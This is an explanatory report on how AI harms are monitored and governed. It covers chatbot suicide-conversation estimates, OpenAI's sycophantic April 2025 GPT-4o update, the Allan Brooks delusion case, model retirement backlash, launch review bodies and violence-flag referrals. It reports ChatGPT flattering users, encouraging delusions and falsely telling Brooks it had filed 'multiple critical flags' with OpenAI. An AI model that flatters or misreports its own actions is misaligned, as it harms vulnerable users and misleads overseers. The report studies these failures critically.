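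Many harms never reach either collection. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, keep a record and disclose it. The people running the database then have to find the report and accept it as relevant. If half of cases passed each of these six stages, only one in 64 would appear. Sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking people who complain publicly are the most likely to appear, while slow or widely spread harms, and harms to people with little access to the press, are the least likely.

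Chatbot conversations are also private. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who, before her death, told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, parents or best friend. Unless someone reads the conversations after such a death, nobody has a reason to report it as an AI incident.

Better records let reviewers track the rate of a harm, as with self-driving cars. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that companies testing these cars in California must report collisions, and that the state also records the miles driven. By contrast, the AI Incident Database held only 75 self-driving incidents from more than ten years, and reports of them appeared 170 days late on average.

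In the United States, crash reports for such cars rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. Reports per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. Chatbot providers could count conversations as easily as car companies count miles, but the law rarely requires them to publish the figures.

### Separating the rate from the amount of use

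*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, by Isaak Mengesha and colleagues, offers a method for working with the poor data available. The method begins with a precisely worded "monitoring question" of the form "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" The subject is who or what is at risk, the opportunity is what exposes them to the harm, and the risk event is the harm to count.

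Whether a harm appears to be growing can depend on the denominator reviewers use to calculate its rate. If a provider divided the number of harmful replies about suicide by the total number of conversations, a surge of people asking for help with spreadsheets would lower the rate without making anyone safer. Dividing by the number of conversations about suicide avoids this problem.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two periods, using direct measurements, such as crash filings, where they exist. If there are none, the analyst combines partial sources or, failing that, asks experts for a plausible range. If that range spans more than two orders of magnitude, or the experts can't agree, the analyst abstains. Confidence in the result is only as high as confidence in the weakest estimate. The number of genuine cases in incident databases sets a minimum for the harm.

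Comparing the two periods gives one of four trajectories, or none.

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Investigate urgently and consider regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Keep watching, in case the safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protect the people who are still exposed |
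| Receding | Falling | Falling | Keep the measures that came before the fall |
| Unclassifiable | Either trend is unclear | Either trend is unclear | Collect better data |

To allow for error, the analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of two around an estimate of 4 million means a 95% chance that the true figure lies between 2 million and 8 million. A computer draws thousands of random values from these ranges and classifies each result by trajectory, treating changes of less than about 5% as flat. This produces a weight for each possible trajectory.

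This works best for harms that arise in ordinary use. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan harassment won't declare it, and failed attempts leave no victim to report them, so both harm and exposure are hard to estimate. Abraham and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Mengesha's, rely more on judgement. They adapt the phases that health agencies use for epidemics, from "no evidenced occurrence" to "rare and mitigated". They found that statistical models alone could not reliably assign a harm to a phase, so they gave the final decision to a panel of experts.

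### US conversations about suicide and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to conversations in which US users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked how many of these conversations, in 2024 and in 2025, involved a chatbot encouraging or failing to discourage such thoughts or acts.

The incident databases were little help. A language-model search of the AI Incident Database found two matching entries for 2024, both individual suicides, and 12 for 2025, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm. Two of the 2025 entries accounted for almost all of the increase in cases. One was about chatbot personas designed to promote harm. The other was about OpenAI's own statement on how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, so the company's disclosure itself made the record look far worse.

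Matching entries in the OECD monitor rose from eight to 77. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

They therefore built their main estimate from other sources, in four steps:

1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and 850 million in December 2025. About 18% were in the United States.
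2. ChatGPT's share of traffic to the main chatbots fell from roughly 75% to 60%. Scaling up to cover the other chatbots gives about 34 million weekly US users at the start of the period and 243 million at the end.
3. Applying OpenAI's October 2025 estimate, that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal intent, to the whole period gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
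4. Based on OpenAI's test results, the researchers assumed that 60% of these conversations got an undesired response until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. That gives about 2.4 million undesired responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Exposure tripled while undesired responses grew by a factor of about 1.7, so the rate fell from roughly 60% to 33%. Dividing 1.7 by 3 shows that the new rate was a little over half the old one. (The paper prints this fraction upside down, as 3/1.7, but gives a result of 0.55, which is about right.)

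With uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the weights were 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating. The method is designed to move weight to "unclassifiable" when the simulated results point in different directions, so the 58.6% is not the probability that the rate fell. Without that adjustment, the same inputs give a probability of about 82% that the rate fell by more than 5%, and about 14% that it rose by more than 5%.

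### Testing the inputs

Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium, which seems too high for the totals. OpenAI measured the 0.15% share once, nearly two years after the start of the period, and people may have become more willing to confide in chatbots by then. In a December 2025 survey, 32% of US adults said they had used one for health information, twice as many as in 2024. If the true share of relevant conversations in 2024 was half of 0.15%, there were about 2 million of them that year and 1.2 million undesired responses. Exposure would then have grown sixfold, and undesired responses would have more than tripled.

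The rate for 2024 would still be 60%, however, because the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesired responses. Errors in the number of users or the 0.15% figure therefore mostly cancel out of the rate. The simulation leaves out this effect because it draws harm and exposure independently. The accuracy of the rate depends on whether the figures of 60%, 20% and 8% are right.

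OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to provoke bad responses, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Bad replies were probably rarer in real conversations in both years, perhaps much rarer, so the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably too high.

The direction of the change is more believable. OpenAI estimated that, in real traffic, replies about suicide and self-harm fell short of its standard 65% less often than with the GPT-5 version released in August 2025. This is close to the 60% reduction, from 20% to 8%, that the researchers assumed. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the share of replies that met the standard rose from 77% to 91%.

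The size of the earlier improvement is less well supported. The researchers' figures imply an 87% fall in undesired responses between GPT-4o and the October version of GPT-5, but clinicians who judged a sample of 630 responses for OpenAI found a fall of only 52%. Applying the clinicians' figure from August 2025 onwards would raise the 2025 total to about 5.3 million and the rate to about 43%. The rate would still fall, but by much less. The clinicians also agreed with one another on what counts as a bad reply only 71% to 77% of the time.

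#### What yearly totals hide

All of the estimated improvement came after July 2025, which a comparison of whole years can't show. Recalculating month by month from the same inputs gives about 130,000 undesired responses in January 2024, 650,000 in July 2025 and 130,000 again in December 2025. On these figures, the problem grew fivefold and then shrank to its original size, although seven times as many people were using chatbots. With the clinicians' smaller improvement, the December figure would be about 450,000. Reviewers deciding what to do in January 2026 would need to know which December figure was closer to the truth, but the label "mitigating" fits both.

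#### Other companies and newer figures

The estimate also assumes that every chatbot behaved like ChatGPT and had similar users. This assumption matters more each year as ChatGPT's share of traffic falls. As of May 2026, Google had not released a comparable figure for Gemini. Companion services have fewer users, but many of them are teenagers, and most of the best-known suicide cases involve teenagers. A separate estimate for teenagers might change in a different direction from the overall one.

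Some newer disclosures are hard to use for this purpose. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI gave no baseline, so reviewers can't tell from that number whether threats are becoming more common. A later increase could also mean that OpenAI had lowered its threshold for contacting the police. Regular reports are due to begin in early 2027, which should at least allow comparisons between periods.

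OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October 2026 (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*). The same month, the child safety group Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT for Teens failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Outside tests can't show how often teenagers encounter these failures. But if testers repeated the same prompts every few months, they could show, without relying on the company's own grading, whether the replies were improving.

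#### A bad reply is not an injury

An undesired response is also different from an injury. A reply that expresses sympathy but doesn't mention a crisis line might fall short of the standard without doing any damage, and a reply that meets every rule might still leave someone feeling dismissed. Neither the estimate of 4 million nor the handful of individual cases in the databases therefore measures how many people chatbots have injured.

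### Does a falling rate excuse a rising total?

Taken at face value, the estimate means that a user who mentioned suicide was less likely to get a bad reply in 2025 than in 2024, yet about 1.6 million more conversations included one. The rate better shows each user's risk and whether a provider's safeguards are improving. The total matters more to crisis services and families, who deal with the consequences.

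Even if the rate of harm falls, a person whom a chatbot encouraged to attempt suicide in 2025 was wronged just as seriously as someone in the same position a year earlier. The improvement may reduce the provider's blame, because it suggests the provider was taking more care. But it also suggests that the earlier rate was avoidable, so reviewers should ask whether the provider could have made the same changes sooner.

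Providers are also partly responsible for exposure, since they decide how widely to release a chatbot and how hard to promote it. A provider that expects use to triple can work out beforehand that the rate of harm must fall by two-thirds just to keep the total steady. Van de Poel's condition that experimenters scale up deliberately would count against, for example, promoting the chatbot to more teenagers before its replies to them had improved enough.

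Judging a provider by the total alone would be a mistake, because a company could cut its undesired responses about suicide to almost nothing by making the chatbot end every conversation on the subject, and some people would then tell no one. The trajectories also don't show how large a harm is, since a "receding" harm may still affect far more people than an "escalating" one that has just appeared.

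Benefits complicate the judgement further. Mengesha and colleagues say that a full analysis must consider net harm, subtracting any harm the technology prevents by replacing something worse. The comparison is fairly clear for self-driving cars, because many of their journeys would otherwise have had a human driver. It is harder for chatbots, because a conversation with one might replace calling a friend, seeing a therapist, searching the internet or talking to no one.

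In an October 2025 survey, 35% of US adults aged 18 to 49 said they used AI tools for mental health support at least once a week. This figure reflects demand for such support but doesn't measure whether it helps. To find that out, researchers would have to compare these users with similar people who had no chatbot. Such comparisons can have surprising results. In the trial of chatbots as medical assistants, the control group did better.

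Even if chatbots prevent more suicides than they contribute to, they help and harm different people. Comfort for a lonely adult does not compensate the parents of a teenager who died. A large net benefit would be a strong argument against withdrawing a chatbot altogether, but a much weaker one for leaving a known fault in place, because the provider can often correct the fault and keep the benefit.

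## What happens inside a company when warning signs appear?

A provider can correct a known fault only if the people who notice it can get somebody to act. The best-documented case is OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model until August 2025. OpenAI published two accounts of an update that went wrong in April 2025. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Before the update, the company already had two warnings that ChatGPT was affecting some people badly, one from its own research and one sent by email.

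### The study of heavy users

In autumn 2024, OpenAI began its first study of users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT, working with the MIT Media Lab. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to analyse more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them, and collected 4,076 survey responses. They built 25 classifiers to detect signs such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. Even among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a small number triggered some in more than half of their conversations.

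The other half of the research was a randomised trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. The nine conditions combined three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal and free choice).

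People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on it, even after the researchers allowed for their earlier scores. Each additional unit of daily time was associated with a predicted rise of 0.10 points in emotional dependence, on a scale of 1 to 5, and 0.03 in loneliness, on a scale of 1 to 4. The effect of voice was less clear. For the same amount of use, voice users did slightly better than text users, but the advantage faded among heavier users.

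The researchers assigned the version and topic at random, but participants chose how long to chat. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have chatted more. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how they would have fared without one. It also provides little evidence about extreme use, because the average participant spent just over five minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes.

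The safety researchers came away with the simple idea of nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough. Nothing came of the idea for months, until reports emerged of how severely some users had been affected.

The colleagues' doubts were partly fair, since the study couldn't establish that long sessions caused the harm. But a reminder to take a break is easy to add and remove, so the study's weakness was a better reason to test one than to do nothing. OpenAI could have shown the reminder to a random sample of users and measured the result, as it does with new models.

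In March 2025, the month the study appeared, people emailed Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders to say that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of psychological distress, so they had no way of knowing how many such conversations there were.

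### The April 2025 update

Late in training, OpenAI has a model write replies to prompts, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether a reply is correct and safe. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so rewarding their approval probably made the model more sycophantic.

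Engineers produced many candidate versions and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. In trials, users preferred a version that staff called HH. Each of the company's checks missed the problem for a different reason.

| Check | What it found | Where it failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good results | No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's own Model Spec discouraged it |
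| Safety tests that could block a launch | HH was among the best candidates | They dealt mostly with harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users (an A/B test) | Users preferred HH and were more likely to return daily | Flattery can raise both measures |
| Hands-on testing by staff | HH felt "off" | The company gave the testers' judgement less weight than the numbers |

The two accounts differ over what the testers noticed. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. In that case, the launch process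 had no reliable way to turn staff doubts into formal objections.

OpenAI says it had to choose between withholding the update because of the testers' subjective impressions and releasing it because of the trial's good results. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call". A sycophancy score would have made the testers harder to overrule, and such a test was clearly feasible, because Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance, but had not yet made that research part of its launch process.

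#### Withdrawal

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained of absurd praise. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

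The response was fast, but the fault was also unusually easy to see because many users found the praise ridiculous and complained about it in public.

OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic, though less so than HH. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI told the public that GG gave "more balanced responses", which was reassuring only in comparison with HH. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

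#### New launch rules

The first public explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison found this explanation "relatively thin" but compared the longer account of 2 May to a good post-mortem on a service outage (Willison, 2025).

In that longer account, OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with personality, reliability, deception or invented facts, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

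OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative evidence matters most, because it addresses the decision that went wrong. But the company didn't say who would judge whether an objection was serious enough, or promise to publish objections that managers overruled, so outsiders can't tell how often the rule has stopped a launch.

### Allan Brooks

GG was again the default version of ChatGPT when Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, came to believe he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. Longreads dates his conversations to three weeks in May 2025, after HH was withdrawn. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they lasted 300 hours, or about 14 hours a day. ChatGPT encouraged the belief and convinced him that the technology the world depends on was in imminent danger. He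 eventually broke free with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI. It answered that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and that people would review the conversation. This was untrue, because ChatGPT had no way to report a conversation to OpenAI. But Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, found the claim so convincing that he asked the company whether it had added the ability since he left.

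Brooks also contacted OpenAI's human support staff repeatedly. He described the psychological harm and included excerpts from the conversations. The staff sent largely generic replies, with advice on personalisation settings, and did not escalate the case to the company's Trust and Safety team.

With Brooks's permission, Adler ran some of the classifiers from the OpenAI and MIT research on the transcripts. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming his uniqueness. OpenAI had made the classifiers public but had not said whether it used them on live conversations. Adler told Nolan that the classifiers' signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

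Those percentages come from a single case that Adler already knew had gone badly, so they don't show how many harmless conversations the classifiers would also flag. Phang and colleagues designed the classifiers to describe patterns across many users and didn't expect them to be precise about individual interactions. Still, the results suggest that OpenAI could have used the classifiers to select conversations for closer inspection. The company didn't need a classifier to find Brooks, because he had written in to describe the problem himself.

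OpenAI replied that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT. It said it had since improved responses to people in distress and now encouraged breaks during long sessions. This addresses part of the criticism but does not explain why the support staff missed the case.

The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It validated users less than its predecessor and challenged delusional thinking more. Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists compared the two models that October and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. However, it could not detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation, as they had with Brooks.

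Outsiders struggle to check whether such improvements last. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which ran GPT-5 and GPT-4o through 14 scenarios of 20 turns each, reports that the same API endpoint produced opposite behaviour when tested again two months later. An auditor who doesn't know when a company has changed a model can't tell whether a good result still applies.

### Can a company take a model back?

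HH was in service for only a few days, too short for many people to build habits around it. GPT-4o itself was 15 months old when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. The reaction was so strong that the company reversed its decision for paying customers within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

Many of the protesters used the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 of their posts and found that 27% expressed some kind of attachment, such as companionship. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English reactions, quotes a Japanese user who had "cried all morning". Others had practical complaints. One wrote that losing the model without notice was "a huge blow to business", and paying customers objected to losing the right to choose their tools.

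OpenAI had some reason to expect this. In its survey with MIT, both ordinary and heavy users of voice mode seemed sensitive to changes in the model's voice or personality, and heavy users reported slightly more distress.

The protests do not prove that the old model was better for the people who missed it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested users' claims that GPT-4o's successors were cold and disputes that the newer models were less empathetic. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which makes their attachment a safety concern. That is a good reason not to let protests decide whether a model is kept, but the users' distress was real, and OpenAI had helped cause it by building a product that invited attachment.

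OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o was more orderly. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. By then, paying users had had about six months to try the alternatives. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on any given day. But ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of daily users, so that is still hundreds of thousands of people.

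Some organisations kept GPT-4o in their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Deployers could keep using it in their own products for longer, until 14 January 2027 according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). A company can therefore retire a model from its own chatbot while people continue to use it elsewhere, perhaps without knowing.

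Users kept campaigning for GPT-4o after OpenAI retired it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,400 posts by theme. About 30% concerned experiences with GPT-4o or trust in OpenAI, and nearly 10% concerned users' rights and the governance of AI. In October 2026, a supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, so that people could run it themselves. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 describes the proposal in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). Publishing the weights would keep users from losing the model again, but OpenAI could never again withdraw it or add safeguards to it. That would be a serious drawback for a model with this history.

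The problem extends beyond GPT-4o. In November 2026, OpenAI set a retirement date for a much newer model, and *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) quotes users who called the change "painful". A longer overlap between the old and new models should help people who need to move their work, but it may only postpone the loss for someone who regards the model as a friend. To be able to reverse a release without causing new harm, a company therefore has to notice an unhealthy attachment within weeks, before people have organised their lives around it.

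### Who can stop a launch?

Large providers have several bodies that review their decisions, but few can stop a launch. The table shows the main review bodies as the companies described them in 2024 and 2025.

| Company | Body | Power over a launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee, made up of board members | Can delay or halt a release |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff | Recommends, and management decides |
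| OpenAI | Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, made up of outside specialists | Advises only |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Decide together whether safeguards against catastrophic risks are good enough for release |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake | Can appoint most of the board, but does not approve launches |
| Google | Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, made up of senior staff | Reviews models before release, though it is less clear whether its objection is binding |
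| Microsoft | Deployment Safety Board, shared with OpenAI | Approves the most capable OpenAI models before Microsoft deploys them |
| Microsoft | Aether, a committee of researchers and engineers | Advises only |

Much of the formal power to block a release at these companies concerns catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The April update changed the personality of an existing product, and neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions the board committee that had the power to delay it. That power is of little use if nobody thinks to refer a problem like flattery to the committee.

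An approval requirement can also fail because people ignore it. In 2022, without the Deployment Safety Board's approval, Microsoft ran a small test in India of a Bing search engine that used an early version of GPT-4. The company at first denied this, then confirmed it in 2024.

OpenAI's expert council has a different weakness, because the company can announce a plan before asking for the council's advice. When OpenAI formed the council in October 2025, it said that it remained responsible for its own decisions. That month, Altman announced that adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. The company said that it would ask the council how this might affect users' well-being, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Advisers consulted after an announcement can improve the details of a plan, but they will find it much harder to argue that the company should drop it.

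#### The head of ethics

Several outlets reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had left after less than a year, including The Irish Times in *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* credits the Financial Times for the story. The repetition adds little independent confirmation, but OpenAI's response confirms the departure. A spokesperson thanked Bakalar for her contributions, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦理主管Chloé Bakalar悄然离职，在岗不到一年* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times report.

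The claim that she was OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist is less certain, because it comes from unnamed people familiar with her work. They said she studied ethical approaches to developing models, relations between people and AI, and the debate about machine consciousness. None of these reports describes her as having the power to stop a launch. Kanchwala (2026) adds in *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?* that OpenAI had named no replacement, and that two senior safety and alignment leaders, Johannes Heidecke and Joshua Achiam, had also left that year.

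The spokesperson said that no single person or team owns ethics at OpenAI, and that several research teams help build it into the models. This is partly reasonable, since one ethicist could hardly review every update, and the engineers who choose the reward signals already make ethical choices. But sharing responsibility this widely risks the problem of many hands, in which it is hard to hold any one person responsible. In April 2025, people on the right team noticed the flattery and raised doubts before the launch, but someone else had the authority to decide.

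### Did growth override review?

Critics argue that OpenAI's commercial goals overrode its safeguards. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher there, told the New York Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky. She said some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She had tested an earlier OpenAI model in 2020 and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance about eating disorders and suicide.

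Since early 2023, OpenAI had tracked how often people used ChatGPT. By April 2025, their daily or weekly return rate had become an important measure for the product team. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees, he told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

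OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said that the company wants ChatGPT to help people reach their goals, and pays attention to whether they return because that shows it is useful. People do return to products that help them, but people who have become dependent also return, and a count of daily users doesn't distinguish between the two groups. OpenAI had a specific reason to worry about this, because its study with MIT had found that the heaviest users had the worst outcomes on average.

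OpenAI has also made choices that worked against its growth. In 2021, after a debate about Replika, which had been using OpenAI's technology, the company barred developers from using its models for adult content. It withdrew HH within days, although the trial had suggested that it would bring people back more often. It then replaced GPT-4o with a model that flattered users less, and many of them disliked the change.

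The evidence supports a narrower charge than the one critics make. OpenAI accepts that it gave users' approval more weight than its testers' doubts in the April launch. Staff accounts also suggest that the company kept a sycophantic version in March's GG because of its other strengths, and did not pursue the proposal for break reminders. None of this establishes that anyone knowingly accepted psychological harm in exchange for growth, and the reports of the October memo do not show that staff weakened a particular safeguard to meet the memo's target.

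A company can give growth too much weight without anyone intending harm. The April trial produced a precise figure for return rates that favoured release, while the testers who objected had only a feeling that something was off. OpenAI could reduce this imbalance by not counting higher return rates in an update's favour until it has resolved testers' objections. It is harder to say whether its competitors handle such conflicts better. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed dozens of people from OpenAI. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft may look better partly because fewer of their employees have described what happened before a launch.

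## When should a company act on what a user has said?

Withdrawing a bad update protects every user at once, but sometimes the danger comes from what one user is planning. A man who tells ChatGPT that he wants to shoot his manager may mean it, or he may be venting or writing a thriller. Someone may die if OpenAI stays silent, but if it calls the police, armed officers may turn up at the home of a man who posed no threat.

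### From a flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which the company published on 28 April, describes how it deals with users who may be violent:

1. Automated systems, such as classifiers and blocklists, flag a conversation or account.
2. Trained staff read the flagged messages, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for closer review.
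3. If the user has committed a serious enough violation, OpenAI bans the account. It may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones. The user can appeal.
4. If the case suggests serious harm outside the chat, staff investigate further and assess the risk against structured criteria. Only a small share of cases get this far.
5. If the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

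In August 2025, OpenAI said that it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, and the April rule on referrals covers only harm to others. ChatGPT instead gives suicidal users details of crisis services and encourages them to contact someone they trust. If the user is a teenager with a linked parental account, OpenAI may alert the parent. For adults, the company announced a "trusted contact" feature, which lets users choose in advance whom OpenAI should notify if they seem to need support.

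There is a good case for this difference, since a suicidal adult threatens nobody else and a police visit can make a crisis worse. But it leaves out people like Sophie Rottenberg, who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but hid them from her therapist. Alerting a trusted contact would help only users who had already named one.

Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticised OpenAI for revealing so little about how the system works. OpenAI has reason to keep some details secret, because someone planning an attack could use them to avoid detection. That risk doesn't apply to basic figures, such as how many flags staff dismiss or how long a flagged conversation waits before someone reads it.

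#### What OpenAI added in October

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced several milder measures. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking. Teenagers will no longer get practical information about weapons and security systems, even if their questions look harmless.

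In the same announcement, OpenAI reported more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter. By its count, ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users in September, so that is about one referral per five million users. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not break the figure down by place or outcome, or say how many chats it had ended and accounts it had banned. OpenAI linked to two news items about referrals that had made a difference, but two successes are weak evidence about the others.

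OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026, and the company plans to update it every six months. Bot Mutiny notes that the report will include anonymised examples and "relevant data". The most useful data would be the share of referrals that police thought worth pursuing and the number of violent users whom OpenAI had flagged but not referred.

### Why most flags are wrong

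False positives are a particular problem here, because so few people plan violence. Suppose 800 of a chatbot's 800 million users are planning an attack, and a detector flags 90% of those planners and only 1 in 10,000 of the other users. It will flag 720 planners and about 80,000 other people, so fewer than 1% of its flags will be correct.

Even such an accurate detector is wrong about most of the users it flags, because so few users are planning an attack. Before any flag, the odds that a particular user is planning one are about one to a million. The detector flags 90% of planners and 0.01% of other users, so a flag multiplies the odds by 9,000. That is strong evidence, but it raises the odds to only about nine to a thousand. For at least half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless user in 1.1 million.

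Engineers could make the detector stricter, but it would miss more real cases. If a stricter version wrongly flagged one user in a million and caught 30% of the planners, it would produce 240 correct flags and 800 wrong ones. About 23% of its flags would be right, but it would miss 560 planners instead of 80.

Human review can make referrals more accurate. Suppose reviewers check every flag from the original detector, recognise 90% of the planners and pass on 1% of the harmless users. They will refer 648 planners and 800 harmless people, so about 45% of their referrals will be right. But these rates assume that reviewers notice things the detector missed. If both rely on the same ambiguous sentence, the reviewers will often repeat the detector's mistake.

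Even under these generous assumptions, more than half of the people referred would be harmless, so a company that never refers a harmless person is almost certainly missing dangerous ones.

### The people who read the flags

At five minutes each, the 80,720 flags in the example would take about 6,700 hours to review, or a month's work for 42 people. Difficult cases take much longer. At an ordinary reading speed, Allan Brooks's million-word conversation with ChatGPT would take one reviewer about 67 hours to read.

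OpenAI seems to have too few people reviewing ChatGPT messages. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that searches through millions of them and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. Sarah, one of the people in the article, used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living.

A backlog of flagged conversations undermines a rule about imminent danger. If nobody reads a threat to attack a school on Friday until the following week, the review comes too late, however good the reviewer's judgement. Reviewers can reduce this risk by reading the most urgent flags first, but they depend on the software to recognise urgency. A company that lowers its threshold for review without hiring more reviewers may make matters worse, because the additional flags will delay review of the serious ones.

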